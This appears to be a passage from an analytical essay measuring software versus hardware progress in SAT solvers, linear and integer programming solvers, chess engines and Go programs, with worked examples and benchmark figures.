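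Biere and colleagues call the experiment "bogus" and found errors in it that favoured hardware. Fichte and colleagues had not checked the solvers' answers, and some of the old programs gave wrong ones. The old version of Chaff, for example, reported a solution to a formula that has none, within a tenth of a second and without making a single guess. Biere and colleagues found at least nine conflicting answers from the old solvers on the new machine, and argue that correcting the errors would put new software well ahead. Because the errors hurt software and the choice of problems hurt hardware, the test supports only rough parity between the two.

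### Competition results from 2024 to 2026

Kissat won again in 2024, solving 306 of 400 problems against 290 for the runner-up (Heule, Iser and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2024*, 2024). The other leading solvers were descendants of earlier versions of Kissat, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*.

Totals from different years are not comparable, because the organisers change the problems and sometimes the machines. But in 2025 Kissat's developers entered essentially the same program as the year before (Biere, Faller and colleagues, 2025, *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025*), which allows a year of progress to be measured on the same problems and machines. In *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) report that the year-old Kissat solved 321 problems and the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB,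 solved 327. The winner solved ten more formulas that have a solution and four fewer that have none. Its overall score, the average running time with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit, was 6.5% better.

The 2026 winner, like the 2005 winner, combined an existing solver with a new preprocessor. Its preprocessor, satsuma, looks for symmetries. For example, if swapping two variables leaves a formula unchanged, half of the search mirrors the other half, so the solver can skip it. In *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat*, Anders, Codel and Heule (2026) tested satsuma's latest method with the solver CaDiCaL. The method improved the score by 22% on the 2025 problems, more than three times the previous year's gain, but by only 12% on the anniversary collection. The competition now has a separate ranking for solvers written or tuned by AI.

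SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that satsuma and Kissat together solved 276 problems, with one processor core and 5,000 seconds per problem. Mallob, the winning parallel solver, also used satsuma and solved 300 with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds. With 800 cores and 200 seconds, or five times as much processor time, Mallob solved 301.

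## Linear and integer programming solvers

Optimization solvers look for the best of many workable plans, such as the cheapest way to assign aircraft to flights, whereas a SAT solver looks for any solution that works. Airlines, power companies and manufacturers pay for optimization solvers. Developers have timed old releases against new ones, so the record of progress goes back to 1988.

### How the solvers work

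Suppose a workshop makes cabinets and desks. A cabinet earns $500 and takes 6 sheets of plywood and 1 hour of painting. A desk earns $400 and takes 4 sheets and 2 hours. The workshop has 24 sheets and 6 painting hours a day. Finding the most profitable plan is a linear program (LP), because profit, plywood and painting time all rise in proportion to the number of pieces made. If the workshop can leave a desk half finished overnight, the best plan is 3 cabinets and 1.5 desks, for $2,100. If it must finish every piece the same day, the problem becomes a mixed-integer program (MIP). The best plan is then 4 cabinets and no desks, for $2,000, while rounding the LP solution down to 3 cabinets and 1 desk earns only $1,900.

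On a chart with cabinets on one axis and desks on the other, the feasible plans fill a four-sided area, and at least one corner is a best plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to corner as long as the profit rises. Here it starts with no furniture, moves to 4 cabinets ($2,000) and then to 3 cabinets and 1.5 desks ($2,100). It stops there because the next corner, 3 desks, earns only $1,200. On large problems the method can take millions of steps. Extra processor cores hardly help because each step depends on the one before, as *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms* (Rothberg, 2026) explains. Developers made the method faster by finding better rules for choosing the next corner and by skipping the zeros that fill most of a large table of constraints.

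Barrier methods, which grew out of a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar, go through the middle of the area instead. A penalty keeps the plan away from the edges, and the solver weakens the penalty step by step until the plan is almost optimal. Each step requires solving a large system of equations, but few steps are needed and many cores can share the work. A final procedure called crossover then moves the plan to an exact corner.

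For the whole-number problem, a solver first ignores the whole-number rule and solves the LP. The answer includes 1.5 desks, so the solver splits the problem in two. With at least 2 desks, the best plan earns $1,800. With at most 1 desk, the LP gives 3⅓ cabinets and $2,067, so the solver splits again. The best plan earns $1,900 with at most 3 cabinets and $2,000 with at least 4, so after five LPs the solver has shown that the best whole-number plan earns $2,000. In this method, called branch and bound, the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of variables, but the solver can drop any branch whose LP is no better than the best whole-number plan so far.

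Cutting planes can make the branching unnecessary. Adding an eighth of the plywood limit to a quarter of the painting limit shows that the total number of cabinets and desks cannot exceed 4.5, so a whole-number total cannot exceed 4. This new constraint rules out the plan with 1.5 desks but keeps every feasible whole-number plan, and solving the LP again gives 4 cabinets. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes a supply-chain problem on which the 1997 version of the solver CPLEX examined 489,870 subproblems. The 2007 version added 215 cutting planes and examined 12.

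### From CPLEX 1.0 to Gurobi

Robert Bixby founded the company behind CPLEX with Janet Lowe in 1988 and later co-founded its competitor Gurobi, so he has had a commercial interest in showing progress. He also had the old programs, and his first long comparison, which ended in 2001, found improvements of about a thousandfold each from machines and algorithms. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby 2012) gives improvements for 1988 to 2004 of 1,600-fold from machines and 3,300-fold from algorithms, or about 59% and 66% a year.

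The algorithmic figure compares the 1988 program's only method, the original simplex, with the fastest of three later methods on each problem, so some of the gain comes from having several methods to choose from.

In the mid-1980s, specialists generally thought that linear programming software was mature and that only faster machines would improve it. At the time, an airline had a problem with 4,420 constraints that existing programs couldn't solve. Bixby (2022) reports in *Linear Programming* that the first version of CPLEX ran on it for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer without finding even a feasible plan. A colleague solved the problem in 20 minutes with a barrier method and advised giving up on simplex. Bixby instead tried the dual simplex method, published in 1954, which starts from plans that are too good to be feasible and works towards feasible ones. He added a rule that chooses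 each move by its gain per unit of distance. On one workstation, a later version of CPLEX took 27,765 seconds with the original simplex, 1,400 with the barrier method, 2,440 with the dual simplex and 273 with the dual simplex and the new rule.

Bixby also reran three versions of CPLEX on a production-planning problem with 401,640 constraints. On the same 2-gigahertz machine, the 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59 seconds. This is almost certainly the problem behind Grötschel's 43-million-fold figure. Grötschel gave a time of 82 years, which is how long the 29.8-day run would have taken on a machine a thousand times slower. The software gain on this problem was 43,500-fold, 13 times the average in Bixby's own tests, so Grace was right to suspect that the example was a showcase.

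Progress on MIP was less even. The table shows four comparisons of software on fixed hardware. The first three come from a summary by Koch and colleagues. The yearly rates follow from the average speed-ups.

| Period | Programs | Problems | Average speed-up | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2007 | CPLEX 1.2 and 11.0 | 1,734 | 68 | 30% |
| 1997–2002 | CPLEX 5.0 and 8.0 | 758 | 12 | 64% |
| 2002–2012 | CPLEX 8.0 and 12.5 | 2,928 | 4.7 | 17% |
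| 2001–2020 | Best of several solvers | 105 | 50 | 22% |

At the rate of 2002 to 2012, the twelvefold gain of the previous five years would have taken 16 years. Bixby marks two jumps on a chart of the gains between versions, one in 1994, when the dual simplex method matured, and one in 1998, which he labels "Mined Theoretical Backlog". The ideas behind the second jump had accumulated over forty years. Commercial solvers had relied on much the same branch and bound method since 1975, while researchers had been publishing new kinds of cutting planes since Ralph Gomory's in the 1950s. The generation of solvers that began in 1998 used nine kinds at once, along with better ways of simplifying problems beforehand and of finding good plans early.

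In the same chart, the total gain from CPLEX 1.2 to CPLEX 11.0 is 29,530-fold, more than 400 times the figure in the table's first row. Andrea Lodi obtained the lower figure by comparing the first and last versions, apparently on the same library of problems and with the same time limit of 30,000 seconds. The old version solved only 15% of the problems within that limit, so the comparison doesn't show how much slower it was on the rest. Bixby multiplied the gains between successive versions, which avoids much of this difficulty but also multiplies any errors.

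Whether software improved more than hardware depends on which estimate of the software gain one uses. Bixby extended his series with Gurobi's releases, each 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast as the last, and calculated a 1.3-million-fold speedup since 1991. He concluded that 2017 software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a 2017 machine. With Lodi's figure for the CPLEX years, the software speedup falls to about 2,900-fold, and the old software on the new machine would be slightly faster. Lodi's figure is too low because of the timeouts, but the gap between the two estimates is large enough that Bixby's factor of 300 deserves little confidence.

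### Two decades of solvers on one machine

Koch and colleagues compared old and new solvers directly instead of chaining speedups from one release to the next. For each problem, they took the best time from three solvers of about 2001 and from up to five solvers of about 2020. The old solvers could finish 56 of the 60 LPs and 105 of the 339 MIPs within a day. On these problems, the average speedup from software was 9 times for LP and 50 times for MIP, compared with 20 times from hardware. That is about 12% a year for LP software, 22% for MIP software and 16% for hardware. LP software had improved faster than hardware in Bixby's period, but improved more slowly than hardware in this one. Hardware and software together made LPs about 180 times faster to solve and MIPs about 1,000 times faster.

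Some of the software gain depends on newer hardware. The new programs could use up to eight cores, while most of the old ones could use only one. The factor of 20 for hardware comes from programs running on a single core, so it excludes the benefit of using more cores.

The larger change was that new solvers could finish problems the old ones could not. On the 149 benchmark MIPs that no old solver had finished, the new ones took a geometric mean of 104 seconds, and they finished 123 within ten minutes. Dividing a day by 104 seconds suggests an 830-fold speed-up, but Koch and colleagues reject that figure because it depends on how one counts timeouts, as do the figures for the whole collection, which range from 37 to 8,125. Companies still advertise such figures. Gurobi's *Unmatched Performance* gives an 84-fold improvement since version 1.1, counting each timeout as ten times the limit.

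More computing time would not have helped the old solvers much. Giving them a day per problem instead of two hours, a twelvefold increase, would have let them solve only 14 more problems. Koch and colleagues report that a supercomputer run on 103,680 cores found better solutions to t1717, a MIP from a 2003 collection, but could not prove any of them optimal.

### From unsolvable to easy

Koch and colleagues describe three stages in the history of a typical problem. At first no program can solve it, and the first solution almost always comes from a better algorithm. Running times then fall steadily as algorithms and machines improve. Once the problem is easy, nearly all further gains come from hardware.

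A linear program with 29 million variables was made public in January 2008, and no solver could solve it that year. In April 2009, CPLEX found a solution after 139 days, at 56 hours per step of the barrier method. About ten years later, newer solvers on an 88-core machine needed 16.5 hours, which is 200 times faster. Koch and colleagues call the first year's progress infinite, since the problem went from unsolvable to solvable. They add that this pattern of problems becoming solvable and then being solved faster is much more pronounced for mixed-integer programs.

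Average speed-ups don't include the first stage. In the second stage, cutting planes and similar techniques mainly reduce the number of subproblems. Without branching, the old solvers finished 2 of the 339 MIPs and the new ones 25. A solver that doesn't branch gains little from extra cores, because they are most useful for working on many subproblems at once. Koch and colleagues therefore think that algorithms and hardware reinforce each other less than they used to. They also report that each new algorithmic idea helps a smaller share of problems than the one before.

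### Graphics processors and the LP plateau

Bixby saw no significant improvement in LP algorithms between 2004 and about 2015, then a roughly threefold gain for simplex methods on large problems by 2022. The ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues measured is compatible with this because it also includes 2001 to 2004 and the use of more cores.

Graphics processors (GPUs) seemed unlikely to help, because they are fast when thousands of small processors carry out the same operation at once. That suits neither the simplex method nor the tables of mostly zeros in a typical LP. In 2023 Gurobi wrote that all the evidence so far showed GPUs "aren't well suited" to its kind of solver, but it presented its first GPU results at the end of 2024 and released a GPU version for testing in 2025.

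The change was a switch to a different algorithm, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG). It dates from 2011, according to *Accelerating a Linear Programming Algorithm on AMD GPUs* (2025), and researchers adapted it to large LPs around 2021. In the workshop example, the solver sets a price for each sheet of plywood and each hour of painting. It increases production of any item that earns more than its plywood and painting cost. It then raises the price of plywood or painting if the plan uses more than is available, and lowers the price if some is left over. After many rounds the prices settle at $75 a sheet and $50 an hour, at which the plywood and painting cost exactly $500 for a cabinet and exactly $400 for a desk. Each round uses only multiplication and addition, which a GPU can do in parallel.

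PDHG's drawback is that it is less accurate. On a standard set of LPs, Rothberg, who works at Gurobi, reports typical constraint violations of about one part in 10,000 for PDHG, against one in 100 million for the barrier method and one in 10 billion for simplex. He also compared the methods on six kinds of industrial problem that he generated with a language model. In production planning, doubling the problem size roughly doubled PDHG's running time and tripled the barrier method's. On the largest problems, PDHG on a GPU was faster than the barrier method on a 64-core processor for two kinds of problem, slower for one and about equal for three. When users also needed an exact corner solution, crossover used up much of the time saved, because it runs sequentially and takes longer from an inaccurate start.

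Independent tests show a modest average gain from GPUs. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann 2026) compared solvers on 65 LPs. The fastest program on an ordinary desktop processor averaged 25.3 seconds, the fastest on a data-centre GPU 21.2 seconds, and the same company's solver on a newer GPU 15.1 seconds. LP solvers improved by 12% a year from 2001 to 2020, and at that rate even the larger lead equals less than five years of progress, too little for a ten-year discontinuity. The comparison also favours the GPUs, which are far more expensive. NVIDIA, which makes GPUs, advertises its LP solver as over 5,000 times faster than solvers on ordinary processors, but in Mittelmann's tests on the older GPU it averaged 22.4 seconds.

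Different solvers are good at different problems, however. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* calculates that a virtual best solver would have been about three times as fast as the best single program in January 2026. GPUs may matter most for problems larger than those in the usual tests. Mittelmann tried four GPU solvers on twelve giant LPs, and at least one of them solved eleven. The largest had 250 million variables and took 41 minutes. He gives no times for ordinary processors on these problems, so the size of the gain is unknown.

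Touretzky, Luce and Torres Sanchez report in *Using GPUs to Solve LPs* that PDHG was faster than the default settings on only 72 of the 2,633 models in Gurobi's own collection, and more than twice as fast on 17. They point out that the collection contains few giant models, because customers seldom build a model that no solver can handle. GPUs have helped with a small minority of the LPs that people solve today, but the benefit may grow as companies start to build larger models.

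Meanwhile, the plateau in the older methods seems to have ended, mostly through work on algorithms from the 1950s and 1980s running on ordinary processors. *Global MINLP Optimality, Plus More Performance Improvements* reports that a 2024 release made Gurobi's simplex and barrier methods only 2–4% faster. In late 2026, Gurobi's *What's New* reports gains of 24% for dual simplex and 22% for the barrier method over the previous version. MIP gains also rose, from 13% in the 2024 release to 26% in the 2026 one.

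These release figures come from the seller, and outsiders can no longer check them easily. In 2018 Gurobi published a comparison that made its solver look 2.7 times as fast as CPLEX, using 99 problems it had picked from the benchmark's 240. It later retracted the claim and apologised (Mittelmann 2019, *Benchmarking Optimization Software*). The owners of CPLEX and another leading solver then withdrew from Mittelmann's benchmarks. Gurobi withdrew its remaining results in August 2024, according to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*.

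GPUs have so far helped less with MIP, where different branches need different calculations at the same time. Faster LPs wouldn't help much, since Bixby estimated that slow LPs were the obstacle in only about 2% of MIPs. In a 2026 test on 233 MIPs, NVIDIA's solver on a data-centre GPU found a feasible plan for 225, compared with 227 for a typical commercial solver. But it proved its plan optimal for only 57, compared with 180 for the commercial solver.

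## Chess and Go programs

Developers test a game program against opponents, so the results show only its relative strength, whereas they can time a solver on a fixed set of problems. Chess has the longest record of such relative results for any software, and Go has the most disputed jump in strength.

### What an Elo rating predicts

The Elo formula turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point:

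expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. With a lead of 200 rating points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, so the stronger player's expected score is 1 ÷ 1.32, or about 0.76 points per game. A lead of 50 rating points gives an expected score of 0.57, and a lead of 500 gives 0.95.

The rating gap between two programs also depends on which opponents they play. Hippke gives an example in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. When Stockfish's developers tested each version against earlier ones, version 13 came out 631 points above version 3. On a public rating list where both versions play many other programs, the gap is 379 points.

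### How a chess program chooses a move

A program tries each legal move, then each reply, and so on to some depth. At the end of every branch it evaluates the position, for example as "one pawn ahead". It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking five moves ahead (counting both sides' moves) means evaluating about 50 million positions.

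Most of this work is unnecessary. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead even after the best reply. It then looks at move B, and the first reply it tries wins a knight for the opponent. The program can skip the other replies to B, because B is already worse than A. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, never changes the chosen move. If the program looks at good moves first, searching one level deeper takes about a sixfold increase in speed (the square root of 35) rather than a 35-fold one.

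Other kinds of pruning can cause mistakes. In null-move pruning, the program checks what would happen if it skipped its turn. If it would still be winning easily, it abandons the branch, because a sensible opponent would presumably have avoided the position. This can fail in the rare endgames where having to move is a disadvantage, but the time saved usually far outweighs the occasional mistake.

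Evaluation involves a similar trade-off. A more careful evaluation is more accurate but takes longer, so the program searches fewer positions. Until 2020, Stockfish used a formula that experts had written by hand from chess concepts and then tuned by playing test games.

### Fifty points a year

The Swedish Chess Computer Association tested programs against one another from 1984 to 2023, moving to faster machines every few years. The table shows the leading program at the end of selected years.

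| Year | Program | Machine | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 4 MHz | 1631 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 36 MHz | 2138 |
| 1995 | MChess Pro 5.0 | 90 MHz | 2306 |
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14.0 | 1,200 MHz | 2709 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 1,200 MHz | 2935 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 2,400 MHz, four cores | 3238 |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 2,400 MHz, four cores | 3241 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3,600 MHz, eight cores | 3573 |

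The average gain from 1984 to 2020 was 54 points a year. Grace cites a 1994 estimate of about 40 points a year since 1960. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

These ratings reflect both better programs and faster machines. To isolate the effect of speed, Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, had versions of it play each other at different search depths in the 1970s. Each extra level of depth added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. Since each level requires a sixfold increase in speed, this is about 77 points per doubling. If machines doubled in speed every two years, they would have contributed almost 40 points a year in that range and fewer later on.

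On the Swedish list, the leading program ran on the same 1,200 MHz processor every year from 2001 to 2007, and its rating still rose by 226 points. That is 38 points a year from software alone, somewhat more than half the yearly gain, which is the share Grace estimated for software over the whole period.

### The jump of 2008

In 2008 the top rating rose by 303 points, from 2935 to 3238. At the previous average of 57 points a year, that rise would have taken a little over five years, so it was a discontinuity of about four years. AI Impacts also found a four-year discontinuity and thought it notable because progress had otherwise been so regular.

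The commercial program Rybka had a new version, Deep Rybka 3, and at the same time the association had moved some programs to new machines with four cores and twice the clock speed. Grace used the other programs to separate the two effects. The average program on the list gained 120 points from the new machines, which leaves 183 points for Rybka's improvement. The 183 may be too high, because Deep Rybka could use all four cores, and programs that could use only one would have lowered the average gain.

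Rating lists that kept their old hardware give a cleaner measure. *CCRL 40/40, 40/4 and FRC lists updated (15-08-2008)* (2008) put Rybka 3 about 110 points above its predecessor after almost 500 games, with a warning that early ratings can fluctuate a lot. Given the software trend of 38 points a year and allowing a year between versions, a gain of 110 points is about two years of progress beyond the trend, and a gain of 183 points is about four. Rybka 3 was also 160 points ahead of its nearest rivals, though imitators soon appeared.

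Hippke dismissed the jump as an artifact of the Swedish list and wrote that similar lists do not have it. But in Grace's data, two other lists show large jumps at about the same time, with no change in the machines used.

The top rating rose only three points between 2008, the year of the jump, and 2013. The average gain from 2007 to 2013 was therefore 51 points a year, close to the old trend. A straight-line forecast made in 2007 would have been far too low for 2008 but nearly right for 2013.

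### A modern program on an old machine

Hippke's experiments ran a modern program with less and less computing power. The first, in 2020, used Stockfish 8, a 2016 version without a neural network. It reached a rating of about 3000 with the computing power of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a good home computer in 1997. Garry Kasparov, the champion whom Deep Blue beat that year, was rated about 2850. Hippke thought Stockfish 8 could match him on a 1994 computer with a 100 MHz 486 processor.

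In 2021 Hippke repeated the work, with published settings, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Stockfish 8 played a copy of itself that had half the thinking time. That copy then played another with half its time, and so on through twelve halvings. The table shows some of the steps.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost in the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
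| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The losses are uneven, partly because Hippke played only 100 games for some steps, but they support the rough estimate that doubling computing power adds far fewer points once a program already has plenty of it.

Hippke's second analysis estimated that Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997, rather than 1994. The first estimate relied on general speed ratings for old processors, and the second on measurements of how fast Stockfish itself ran on them. Commercial programs on home computers didn't reach that level until about 2006, so better software was equivalent to around ten years of hardware progress.

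The 1997 date is probably too late for serious games. According to the table, Stockfish needs about 80,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level. Hippke lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200 positions a second, so it would need about 13 seconds a move, while the players in the 1997 match had about three minutes. However, Hippke left the memory at a modern size, and a rating earned against other programs may not carry over exactly to games against people. The claim that a home computer of the mid-1990s could have beaten Kasparov with later software looks sound, but the exact year is unreliable.

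### An old program on a modern machine

The reverse test, running an old program on a modern computer, was harder to set up. Hippke wanted to use Fritz, a leading program of 1997, but found no way to connect it to modern testing software. Rebel 6, another leading program of the 1990s, did work, and it lost all 1,000 games it played against Stockfish.

A clean sweep is little help in estimating the size of the gap. Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium was rated 1,129 points below Stockfish 13 on a modern machine, and with a gap that large, the formula gives the weaker side only about 1.5 points in 1,000 games. Measuring the gap properly would have taken many thousands of games, or much more thinking time for Rebel.

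Hippke then compared two versions closer together, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. In games of 30 seconds or less, the older version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish, so hardware contributed about three doublings to software's five.

Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points when run on the eightfold faster machine. That is half of the 379-point gap on the public list, or 30% of the 631-point gap in the developers' tests, so Hippke credited software with the rest, 50–70% of the progress. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of which rating gap to use.

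### Why the two directions disagree

Christiano asked for both tests in order to separate improvements that help on any computer from adaptations to bigger computers. The first kind matters more for his underlying question, which is how much further software could improve if research effort grew enormously.

A hypothetical example shows how the same two programs can give very different ratios. On an old machine, the old program is rated 2400 and the new one 2600. Each doubling of computing power adds 50 points to the old program and 80 to the new one. The new machine is about 1,000 times faster, which is ten doublings.

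| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2400 | 2900 |
| New program | 2600 | 3400 |
| Gap | 200 | 500 |
| Computing power that closes the gap | New program needs about 6 times less | Old program needs about 1,000 times more |

On the old machine, the new program is 200 points stronger, so it could lose two and a half doublings and still match the old program. On the new machine, it is 500 points stronger, and the old program would need ten doublings, at 50 points each, to catch up. A researcher who ran only the second test would report a thousandfold software gain, although most of that gain is unavailable on the old machine.

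Hippke found that Stockfish's advantage shrank on 386-era machines, because no algorithm can do much when it can search so few positions. *The future of computer chess* (Czub, syzygy and Kaan, 2025) discusses a match on identical hardware between Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, and an April 2020 version of Stockfish. Fruit had 1,000 times as much thinking time and still lost badly. At modern playing strength, the software gain over those fifteen years was therefore more than a thousandfold.

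Neural programs are an even clearer case of adaptation. Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a large neural network, can outplay older kinds of program on a modern graphics processor. Hippke estimates that on a 200 MHz Pentium it would need about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach 3000 points. *Measuring hardware overhang* adds that some older machines could not run the larger networks at all.

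In the discussion of the Fruit match, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that much of the apparent software progress depended on large memories and fast processors, without which nobody could have written such programs. His opponent replied, convincingly, that the 2020 Stockfish would have run on computers from 2005, which already had up to two gigabytes of memory, more than enough for the program. But the opponent accepted that programmers needed fast machines to develop Stockfish, because they test each change by playing many quick games. This supports the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that slow computers make better algorithms harder to find.

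The first ratio is also biased, because nobody tunes modern programs for very slow machines. Hippke guessed that a careful rewrite for old processors might make Stockfish a few times faster on them. An estimate of what today's ideas could do on a 1990s computer should therefore be higher than Hippke's measurement.

### Neural evaluation

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers replaced most of the handwritten evaluation with a small neural network but kept the alpha-beta search. They trained the network on the program's evaluations of millions of positions, each based on a moderately deep search, so that it could estimate the result of such a search without running one. A chess move changes only a few squares, and the program recalculates only the parts of the network that depend on them, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. The technique came from programs for shogi,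 a Japanese relative of chess.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 points over 60,000 games on one processor thread and 89 points over 40,000 longer games on eight threads. In *Stockfish 12 has arrived!*, lkaufman, Lejeune and Schröder (2020) report that the finished release was 116 points stronger than version 11 in a 500-game match, although it examined only 76% as many positions a second. It still searched slightly deeper on average. Lejeune suggested that with a better evaluation the program finds good moves sooner, so it can prune more of the tree.

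Computer Chess Index (2026) rates all the recent versions on one processor at three game speeds, so the jump from version 11 to version 12 can be expressed in years of progress. The table compares that gain, made in the seven months between the two releases, with the rates of improvement before and after.

| Time per player | Before, 2016–2020 (points a year) | Version 11 to 12 (points) | Discontinuity (years) | After, 2020–2026 (points a year) |
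|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 39 | 168 | 3.7 | 42 |
| 1 minute | 32 | 105 | 2.6 | 26 |
| 2.4 minutes | 41 | 90 | 1.6 | 25 |

Neural evaluation was the largest change to chess programs in decades, but it put Stockfish only two to four years ahead of its own trend. The gain was smallest in the longest games. A deep search partly makes up for a poor evaluation, and stronger programs draw more often, which narrows the gaps between their ratings.

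Progress has continued at a similar or slightly slower pace. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 points over version 17, and Stockfish 19, released that September, gained up to 44 more. Pohl (2026) tests each release on fixed hardware in games with 30 minutes per player. Stockfish's rating in these tests rose from 3811 for version 16, released in June 2023, to 3905 for version 19, or 29 points a year.

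Those points depend on unusual starting positions. Games between the best programs nearly always end in a draw from the normal starting position, so Pohl uses openings that give White a large advantage. In 27,000 games, White won 9,835 and Black won 40. Programs at this level therefore improve mostly by winning more often with White and drawing more often with Black.

Stockfish remains the leading chess program. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won the 2026 final of the main computer chess championship by 59 points to 41, its twelfth title in a row. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 63 Elo points. Its opponent, Reckless, was a relative newcomer.

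### Go before AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A position can have more than 200 legal moves, so a tree search widens very quickly. Evaluating a position is even harder, because whether a group of stones will survive may depend on a fight on the other side of the board. The methods that worked in chess produced weak Go programs.

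Go players measure strength differences in stones. The weaker player puts extra stones on the board before the game, and each stone makes up for about one amateur rank. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan for the best players. Professionals have a separate scale with smaller steps.

Grace found that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. One source is a challenge in which the year's best program played strong players in their early teens for a prize, with a handicap in its favour. The handicap programs needed to win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but at another time it did not change for three years. A version of the program Zen that played on a public server from 2009 to 2013 gained close to one rank a year. Doubling the computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher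 levels.

Monte Carlo tree search, which the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, does not need an evaluation formula. To judge a position, the program plays random or nearly random moves until the game ends and the score is easy to count. One such game is almost no evidence, but if White wins 600 out of 1,000, the position is probably good for White. The program starts with a few games for each move, then spends most of its time on the moves that have done well but occasionally tries the others. This builds a tree that is deep along the promising lines and shallow elsewhere.

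By early 2009 the best commercial Go programs were six or seven stones stronger than GNU Go, which was about as good as any program without Monte Carlo methods. If the older methods had not improved since 2006, the Monte Carlo programs had made six or seven years of progress in about three, a discontinuity of three to four years. Some of that lead came from better hardware. Grace's rating data show a few years of fast progress rather than a single jump, since programmers took time to make the method work well.

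### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, combined Monte Carlo tree search with two kinds of neural network. A policy network suggests a few plausible moves, so the search can ignore most of the others. A value network estimates who is winning, which supplements the random games the search uses to evaluate positions. DeepMind trained the networks first on games from a public Go server and then on games AlphaGo played against itself. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, five games to none. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

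The AI researcher Eziezer Yudkowsky regards AlphaGo as a discontinuity. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes him conceding that AlphaGo contained little that was new compared with earlier AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". He argues that having many technical forerunners does not mean playing strength improved smoothly. The president of the British Go Association also called the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength".

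*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) puts the best earlier Go programs somewhat below 2200 Elo points, the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui at over 3000, and Lee Sedol at about 3500. In March 2016 AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 points and a rating of roughly 3740, although five games is a very small sample. On these estimates, the gain over earlier programs was at least 1,540 points.

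Among strong amateurs, one rank is very roughly 200 Elo points. At the long-run pace of one rank a year, 1,540 points is almost eight years of progress. The program Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan two years earlier, in March 2014, which makes the discontinuity about six years. But progress had slowed by then. Crazy Stone had taken more than two years to climb from 5 dan to 6 dan, and at half a rank a year the discontinuity is about 13 years. AlphaGo passes the ten-year threshold only if one uses the recent trend instead of the long-run one.

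Brundage replies that much of the gain came from computing power. The smallest version in DeepMind's tests used 48 CPUs and one GPU and scored around 2200, only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs and scored well over 3000. The program was the same, so hardware alone accounts for more than 800 points. Going from one GPU to 280 takes about eight doublings, so each doubling added about 100 points, the same gain that Grace reported for older Go programs.

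Thinking time accounts for more of the gain. DeepMind ran those tests at two seconds a move, while the match against Lee Sedol allowed minutes a move. Before the match, Brundage extended the trend to about five minutes a move and found that the extra time might be enough to reach Lee's level without improving the program. The older programs would also have played better with minutes to think, so the gain of 1,540 points overstates the difference between AlphaGo and its predecessors under equal conditions.

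The earlier trend also made the result less surprising than it seemed. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated past progress and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was about one year too early. Neural networks were improving other Go programs before AlphaGo became public. Facebook's darkforest had gained two or three ranks within months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016.

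Nobody tested Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's, which would settle the question. Later evidence suggests that they would have remained far behind. A commenter on Christiano's post notes that KataGo, a newer neural program, plays at 5 dan on a single processor core while exploring just one line of play per move. The commenter writes that older programs cannot reach that rank even on large clusters, but still credits hardware, because training such networks became practical only with modern machines. Counting only the processors used during a game leaves out the computing power used for training.

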